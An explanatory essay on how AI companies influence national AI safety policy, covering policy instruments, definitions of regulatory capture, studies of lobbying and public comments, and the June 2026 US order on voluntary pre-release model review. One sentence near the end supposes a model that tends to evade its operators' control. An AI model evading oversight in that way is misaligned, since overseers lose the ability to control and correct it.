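# Commercial influence on national AI safety policy and the instruments governments choose

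## Policy instruments, routes of company influence and the meaning of capture

AI safety policy is the part of public policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Since about 2023 it has focused mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. They have a financial stake in what governments decide, and they know more about their products than any ministry does. Commercial influence means any effect of such financial interests on public policy, whether it helps or harms the public. Accusations that it has distorted AI policy are common, but evidence good enough to settle them is much rarer.

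### What a government can choose from

A policy instrument is the means by which a government tries to change behaviour. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) stresses that instruments are not interchangeable, since voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. Eight instruments recur in AI safety, running roughly from least to most binding.

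Guidance is official advice, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company keeps all the information, and nobody can punish it for ignoring the advice. A voluntary commitment adds a public promise. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The company still keeps the information, and the only penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, no external body could object or demand reasons.

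In testing by agreement, a company lets an outside body examine its model. This is usually a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Testing done before the model is released to the public is usually called pre-deployment testing. The institute can examine only what the company allows and usually has no power to punish anyone. A disclosure law requires the company to publish or report certain facts, such as its safety plan or a serious incident. The company still produces the information itself, but a public authority can take it to court if it fails to disclose those facts or lies about them. The frontier AI laws of California and New York work this way.

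A code of practice explains how to comply with a binding law. The EU has one for general-purpose models. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they have to meet their duties under the AI Act either way, so they document their own conduct, and the regulator can demand the documents and impose fines.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. An injured person sues, and the court can order the company to hand over records and pay damages. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that long-standing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, can do this for AI without new statutes. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, also prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

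Under a licence or pre-approval, a company must give its evidence to an agency before it may sell, and the agency can refuse. Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a familiar example. The FDA is a sector regulator, a body with legal powers over one field, and those powers extend to AI in that field. Export control forbids the sale of listed chips or models to certain foreign buyers without permission. The seller knows the most about its customers, and the government can fine or prosecute sellers that break the rules. Export control restricts where a product goes but may not make the product safer.

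Under almost every instrument, the company remains the main source of information, but instruments differ in whether and when anyone can punish it. The ranking of instruments by how strongly they bind companies is also rough. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private firms. It binds a company less than a code of practice backed by an authority that can impose fines.

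### How companies reach the people who decide

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, catalogued fifteen mechanisms of industry influence. For AI safety, seven routes cover most of the ground, some of them combining several entries in that catalogue:

- Lobbying: a company's staff meet a legislator and propose different wording for a clause.
- Campaign money: a company gives to a politician's campaign or, in the United States, to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
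- Expertise: a company briefs officials on the benefits of its technology and leaves out the risks.
- Control of access to models: a developer lends government testers a model for a week with some features switched off, which limits what they can find.
- Jobs: a company hires a legislator's chief of staff, or a company lawyer takes a government post.
- Standards committees: company engineers help to write a technical standard that a regulator later adopts, or stall the discussion meeting after meeting.
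- Investment promises: a company offers to build a data centre and lets ministers know that a strict law would send the project elsewhere.

Expertise is probably the hardest of these to do without. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews models in which an agency gradually comes to favour industry even though no company has paid it to. The agency needs information that only companies have, and companies share it more readily with an agency whose preferences are close to theirs. The less expertise or money an agency has, the more of its rule-making it may hand over to companies in practice.

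### What counts as capture

Most of these activities are lawful, and some are useful. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally publish the text, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. If a company's comment shows that a required test cannot work, and the agency drops the test, the procedure has worked as intended. The charge of regulatory capture applies to only some cases of company influence.

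The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase appears nowhere in his article. In that article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler held that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. One of Stigler's examples concerns trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one, a difference that road safety does not readily explain.

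Stigler inferred a law's purpose from its effects: find out who gains, and you know what the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject the inference. Nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will always succeed. On their definition an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it turns the rules or their application "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply

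- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely.

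Wei and colleagues adapted this work to AI by defining capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence through some particular mechanism. This excludes policies that fail without any company's involvement, as well as successful lobbying that leaves the public no worse off. Their definition does not require repetition, so a single statute can qualify, which makes it easier to use in a field where most of the laws are new.

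Both definitions depend on "the public interest", and people disagree about what that is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes could serve as the standard, so that capture means shifting policy away from what the legislature enacted. This works fairly well for an agency with a clear mandate, such as the FDA, but not when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all, as it often is in AI safety.

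### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of capture in two contradictory ways. One charge is that companies obtain rules too weak to matter. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and include in it weak enforcement and preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In AI, the result might be a pledge instead of the law a legislature had planned, or duties for the businesses that use a model but not for the company that trained it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than excessive ones. An industry can easily agree to ask for lighter rules because they save every company money.

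But the public does not always lose when industry weakens a rule. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, imagines an industry persuading a regulator to cut a rule's compliance costs from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The public may have lost nothing if the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth.

The contrary charge is that leading companies want strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The argument usually takes its name from Yandle (1983), *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the closures sent them customers. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours market solutions, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. The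 argument does not require anyone to be insincere. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more sales. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that the economist Sam Peltzman saw this in drug approval and in the US bank rules of 2010, while allowing that such regulation may do good on balance. A strict rule can protect both the public and the incumbents, so evidence of one effect does not refute the other.

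How far the argument applies to AI depends on whom a law covers. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft safety bill, attributing it to Anthropic, for treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the complaint that the bill would eventually cover startups. That is plausible if training runs keep growing and the threshold stays fixed, but drafters can meet the objection by setting the threshold higher or letting it rise. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought barriers to entry irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training shuts out small rivals long before the cost of compliance does. Another saw a milder advantage for large companies, which can ask for a law that codifies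 what they already do, so that their competitors have to catch up.

Both charges can be true, of different companies or of different clauses in one law. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, opposes leaving AI unregulated but also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. It also matters who makes the accusation, because *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of FDA rulemaking, found that interest groups tended to see capture where they had failed to get their way.

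### Comparing the text before and after

Coglianese writes that "lobbying is observable; influence is not." Measuring influence requires knowing what a government would have done if the companies had not lobbied. A before-and-after comparison, done in steps, is a rough substitute.

1. Find the earliest draft, or the earliest official promise, and date it.
2. Collect what companies asked for before the text changed, from public comments, letters and lobbying records. Include the requests that failed.
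3. Establish access: which companies met which officials, when, and whether their critics got meetings too.
4. Set the final text beside the draft, clause by clause. Mark the changes that match a request and the changes that companies opposed.
5. Look for other explanations of each match. The government may have feared falling behind China, wanted economic growth, doubted that the rule was technically workable, or followed public opinion.

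The last step requires the most judgement, because companies use these same reasons in their lobbying. If officials were already worried about China before the companies raised it, that worry probably contributed to their decision. Technical doubts count for more when researchers with no stake in the outcome share them.

Skipping steps in an argument for capture leads to bad inferences. Carpenter and Moss describe an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the industry could make good use of the commission. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. The opposite mistake is to find a clause that suits an industry and assume that the industry put it there.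 Even a well-documented match between an industry's request and the text does not show that the public lost by the change. Showing that requires a separate argument about what the draft would have achieved.

The method can also miss influence that takes effect before a draft is published, as Groll and O'Halloran's own model shows. In the model, zero means no regulation, which is what the industry wants, and higher numbers mean stricter rules. If an agency prefers strictness *x* and the legislature gives it enough discretion, the outcome is *x* − β/2α, or zero if that is negative. Here α is the industry's cost of lobbying and β is the trouble that lobbying causes the agency. If the agency wants 10 and β is 4, the outcome is 8 when α is 1. When α falls to 0.2, the outcome is 0. The agency then proposes nothing the industry would dislike, and the industry does not lobby. Anyone who started with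 the published draft would find no requests, meetings or changes, which is a good reason to start with what the government had promised before drafting.

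## What studies across many policy decisions have found

Tracing one clause from first draft to final law is slow, so researchers who want a general picture of company influence on AI policy have mostly counted things that are easier to collect, such as expert opinions, news stories and public comments. Their results disagree in places, largely because each kind of data reveals some forms of influence and hides others.

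### Which routes companies use

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, including a congressional staffer, several academics and think tank staff in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible mechanisms of industry influence, could add to it, and said which mechanisms mattered most at the time.

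| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research, or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
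| Status | Trade on the prestige of their executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and co-host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Support politicians with money or favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Five mechanisms, including the revolving door and public relations, each came up in three to six interviews. Interviewees said companies set the agenda by warning policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and by publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for discussions of law. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details because anyone who argues with them on those terms feels certain to lose.

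The table records interviewees' opinions. Interviewees named agenda-setting in fifteen interviews, but this does not establish that any rule came out differently, and most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about the purpose of regulation, giving 14 different goals. The researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals, and showing people a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. The low figure for donations is probably out of date, since the interviews took place before the industry set up its AI super PACs. Still, much lobbying happens in private, and anonymous interviews with people close to it are one of the few ways to learn about it.

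The ranking is different in news stories. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, searched 100 articles for them and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the first global AI summit (in the United Kingdom), the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and the later summits in South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news about AI regulation.

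The most common category was influence on public debate and knowledge, found in 55 articles. It includes advertising campaigns, exaggerated claims about AI, complaints of unfair treatment and research funding. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. The next most common category was what Birhane and colleagues call elusion of law. Seventeen articles reported a company disregarding an existing law, and 14 reported a company relying on a doubtful interpretation of one. Most of these disputes concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law, so they provide little evidence of how companies influence AI safety rules.

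Lobbying, which 13 of the 17 interviews had put near the top, almost disappeared from the Reuters stories:

| Share of articles containing | Researchers' forum (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Red tape" argument | 28% | 11% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" argument | 24% | 13% |

Companies probably did not stop lobbying during AI summits. A news agency reports speeches, lawsuits and announcements, but a private meeting becomes a story only if somebody reveals it. The search for Reuters stories also kept only those with headlines containing listed words such as "summit", "CEO", "Musk" and "antitrust", which favours public statements and court cases. The researchers on the forum, by contrast, chose stories they found revealing about regulation. The percentages therefore reflect what journalists wrote and how the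 researchers selected it, and are a poor guide to how often companies use each tactic.

The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. In two cases about copyright and privacy, one coder treated a company's public insistence that it had obeyed the law as a further mechanism, misinterpretation of the law, an approach that adds ordinary legal defences to the count.

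Birhane and colleagues also did not require a policy to have changed when they counted an instance, so many of the 249 would not meet the stricter definitions of capture. They call their work descriptive and say it cannot show effects on regulation. It is most useful as a list of things to look for, and that list is broader than the interview study's, which had no separate category for ignoring existing law.

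A study that uses different documents can suggest the opposite. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes a tally of the interest groups that policy historians credit with major changes in US policy. Many were advocacy groups claiming to represent the public, even though business lobbyists were far more numerous. But historians mostly explain changes that happened, so such a tally would mostly miss bills that companies quietly blocked. In AI safety, some of the most serious accusations concern laws that never passed.

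### Whose comments change US rules

Federal rulemaking, with its published proposals and comments, leaves a better record. Tran and colleagues used that record to test a common fear about AI policy, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected comments from 40 AI-related proceedings at ten federal agencies, some proposing rules and others only requesting information. After they removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

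Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations in a comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

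Tran and colleagues interpret this by distinguishing "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, from "honest brokers", who widen the range of options an official can consider. They class businesses as advocates and civil society groups as brokers. That goes further than the data allow, since a comment can cite fifty sources in support of a single option, and the researchers did not record which options each comment favoured. The more serious objection is that citation counts miss information a developer can provide without citing anybody, such as how much a test costs or how its own model performed. If the agency cannot check this information, the company's information advantage is greatest where it cites nothing.

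Tran and colleagues could not measure what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the proceedings had not yet produced a regulation. They point to two other studies. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies do this to build a record that will survive a legal challenge. If Love is right, a company's name in the explanation of a final rule is weak evidence that the company influenced the rule.

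*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. The effect grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. Taken with the AI study, this suggests that businesses may get their way while citing less documented evidence than their opponents. However, the two studies cover different rules and decades, so this is a hypothesis about AI rather than a finding.

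There are good reasons not to apply the older result directly to AI safety. An association between requests and rules doesn't show whether agencies responded to good advice or to pressure. Publicity probably matters as well. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, a related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress limits the influence of interest groups, and AI now gets plenty of that attention. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, analysed prominent rules and found a modest tilt towards lighter regulation, with agencies agreeing with 41 percent of comments asking for less stringent regulation and 35 percent of those asking for more. Tran and colleagues also note that studies using software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found, at best, weak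 associations between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

The findings above concern one public stage of the process. Before many federal rules take effect, a White House office called OIRA reviews them, and outside groups can ask for meetings there. A researcher who read only the public comments would miss these meetings. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, 65 percent of participants represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Rules discussed in a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change. Lobbyists presumably ask for meetings about the rules most open to change, so the meetings may not have caused all of the difference.

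### Whether safety rules invite capture

Other work argues from the features of the AI industry. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson draws three reasons from the paper: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Under these conditions, an agency whose rules go out of date every year could come to depend on a handful of companies for its information.

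The best reply is that these conditions make influence likely but don't show whether it will push towards strict rules or none. The specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak rules, and only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors. The fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, also counts against the idea that incumbents want strict safety law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts that the bill imposed basic documentation and review duties on the largest companies, and that much of the industry fought it hard. Companies that oppose a law may still try to turn it to their advantage once it passes, so Metcalf's warning could prove right. But the warning is a much stronger reason to watch how agencies apply safety rules than to have no rules.

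Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, start from the opposite worry, that companies use safety work to keep binding rules away. They argue that a developer invests in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in those tests. In their view, the promise makes the company look responsible and makes it the authority on how to measure danger. Officials then concentrate on improving the company's voluntary system instead of writing their own requirements. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a larger one. Their examples include Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which the company argued that the newness of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the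 US government to focus on developing these tests, which it called "nascent".

But an argument that suits a company can still be true. If the tests are unreliable, a statute that makes them compulsory will give false reassurance, and a government that wants to require testing later needs somebody to develop the tests first. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the tools fail to protect people. Not everyone in the industry uses the language of safety as cover, either. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spending millions on lobbying while calling "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" the enemy. Voluntary practice can also become law. Frontier developers wrote safety plans by choice before California and New York required them to publish such plans. Whether that supports or weakens Yew and Judge's argument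 depends on whether the legislatures would have asked for more if they had not had the companies' plans to copy.

### What only the drafts can settle

One of Yew and Judge's examples shows what all these counts leave out. In its 2021 comments to the EU on the first draft of the AI Act, Google asked lawmakers to make clear that the Act did not cover open-source software. It also asked them to prioritize techniques that protect privacy by keeping data out of a developer's direct reach, and argued that a company using them would struggle to meet the draft's requirements on datasets or to give authorities direct access to the data. The final Act exempts open-source systems, except for high-risk systems, banned uses and systems with certain transparency duties. It contains no explicit exemption for the privacy techniques.

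A survey of influence mechanisms would classify Google's submission as lobbying, and a study of citations would count its footnotes. Neither would show that the final text partly matched one request but included no explicit exemption in response to the other, or how much either clause mattered to public safety. Even the partial match can't yet be credited to Google, because universities and volunteer programmers who publish open-source software also stood to gain from the exemption. Determining whose request changed the text requires comparing the drafts before and after.

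## The US order of June 2026 on reviewing models before release

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. On 2 June he signed a slightly different order. The first version had leaked by then, and reporters pieced together many of the calls and meetings in between, so we can compare the two texts line by line and ask who wanted each change.

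### Claude Mythos and the first proposals

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that the company says can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about the model. OpenAI soon gave selected organisations a preview of a model with similar abilities.

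The administration had opposed most AI regulation, but in early May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licence for AI models similar to the FDA's approval of medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected. By the week of the planned signing, the latest draft of the order provided only for voluntary review, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.

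The biggest retreat, from possibly requiring a licence to inviting companies to take part, therefore came before the leaked draft. Groll and O'Halloran's model predicts that some influence will take effect this early, and comparing the draft with the final order cannot measure it. Hassett's idea may have been a serious proposal that companies defeated, or a remark that few of his colleagues ever supported.

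### The May draft and the signed order

Cai (2026), in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*, published the draft for Politico on 22 May, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The signed version is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The procedure is the same in both:

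1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity.
2. They set a threshold on those tests. The director of the NSA decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government early access, under terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property.
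4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

| Provision | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
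| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Agencies consult its director | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through its director |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury leads | Treasury leads |

The remaining differences are small edits to wording and numbering. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, identified the same two changes, the shorter window and the addition of the Commerce Secretary. The institute is already part of the Commerce Department, so adding the Secretary mainly gives a cabinet member a formal role in the discussion.

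The May draft would have made sharing models voluntary, though some press reports described it as mandatory. It directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" share models, and it set no penalty for refusing. Its Section 3(c) ruled out using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Trump signed that clause unchanged twelve days later. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly describes the draft as a proposal for "90-day mandatory testing", and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* wrongly says it "would have required companies to provide access".

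Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said that David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the wording against licensing. The source also credited Sacks with the 30-day window and with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Sacks may have secured the clause against licensing before 21 May, or defended it afterwards, but the objections he raised on the eve of the signing cannot have put it in the draft, which already contained it.

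In both texts, the window comes before the developer releases the model to *other trusted partners*, not before public release, as many reports also say of the 30 days. Partners may get the model long before the public does, if the public ever gets it. With a model like Mythos, the government would have had access before the organisations that were patching their own software. A 90-day window would have given officials more time to study the model but could have kept it from those organisations for longer, so the shorter window is not clearly worse for public safety.

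### Who wanted the order changed

Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar until late March 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and continued to advise the president from outside the White House. He also backs Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million opposing AI regulation, according to The Daily Signal. Investors in technology companies generally gain from light rules, so his role warrants close examination. However, the accounts of his intervention describe his arguments and his access to the president, and do not connect the intervention to any particular investment.

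*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) gives the fullest account of those arguments. Sacks accepted that Mythos raised legitimate concerns, but he said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and its competitors were already keeping such models from the public. He suspected "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. White House officials thought he supported the draft until the night before the signing, when he began warning that voluntary review could one day become mandatory. The next morning he called Trump without telling the staff.

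It is less certain that company executives did the same. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and The Washington Post reported that their calls helped to change his mind. Musk called this false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The evidence for Sacks's call doesn't depend on these disputed accounts. Semafor also reported that National Economic Council officials and the vice president's staff were sympathetic to the industry's case.

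The industry was not united. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system, while other technology firms, according to reports that did not name them, pushed to cut the window from 90 days to 14. A company could easily do both, since an order with a short window might give it a predictable process with little burden. Large developers also had less to lose than the dispute suggests, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, examine theirs before release.

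White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. WIRED's sources say that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped make the case by telling officials that models were becoming steadily more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Aides worked through the weekend, and on Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a high-level meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

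The change from 90 days to 30 went in the direction companies had asked for, but not as far as 14 days. Other objections did not change the order. An industry source had questioned why the Treasury, rather than a more expert agency, should have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, but the signed order kept the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. Sacks had warned against any process that might turn into an approval requirement, but the order kept the review process. More than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged him to make testing mandatory, but the order did not do so.

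### Competition with China as the explanation

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. These reasons reflected views he already held, so he probably needed little persuading to postpone it. Both versions of the order open by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and one of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation".

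But competition with China does not explain the timing very well. It was as fierce on Wednesday, when the White House invited executives to the ceremony, as on Thursday, when Trump cancelled, and it had not gone away by 2 June, when he signed a nearly identical text. The overnight change was that Sacks, and perhaps others, had spoken to him. Sacks also used the China argument, so Trump's stated reason is hard to separate from the lobbying. Politico also reported that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies, which might explain a postponement but not the loss of 60 days.

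Speed is a better reason for the shorter window. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that 90 days was a real drawback, because a company that took part would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to examine every model in the queue, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models within three months. These concerns carry more weight because supporters of the order, and not just companies, held them. However, 90 days was the maximum, so a developer in a hurry could have offered ten days or none.

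Not everyone in the administration thought review would help China. WIRED reported that the signing allowed Bessent to explore talks with Beijing about a similar framework covering both countries.

Company pressure, with Sacks as the companies' most effective advocate, is therefore the most likely explanation for the cancellation and for much of the cut to 30 days. Trump's own dislike of regulation helped the companies. CSIS reads the shorter window as a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to industry's concerns about innovation. It is harder to say whether this was capture, because the definitions require a loss to the public. The loss here was up to 60 days of access that developers were free to refuse, and longer access might have delayed the defenders. A charge of capture would be more serious if it concerned the licensing idea that officials dropped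 in early May, but there is much less evidence about why they dropped it.

### How voluntary the review is

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could extend their control to other aspects of AI (both quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Their objections are compatible. The order guarantees the public very little because developers may decline to take part, but it may give officials considerable informal power over developers that want to stay on good terms with the government.

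The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that the review windows, the trusted partners and the clearinghouse "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Sacks's fear therefore had some basis, even though the text rules out formal licensing. The government can also put pressure on developers in other ways. In June it effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, and any company deciding whether to submit its next model would presumably remember that. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that officials who help decide which organisations get a model early can also pick winners and losers, using a secret test that outsiders cannot check.

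The scope is also narrow, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to evade its operators' control, would not become a covered frontier model on those grounds, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements with developers.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order left most of the practical terms to the voluntary framework, which agencies had to design "with AI developers" by 1 August. The White House said the agencies met the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand, but Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details when officials prepared to brief them on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the companies had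 commented on an earlier version but had not yet seen the final one.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the briefing. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework to anyone outside the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework or require its publication. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

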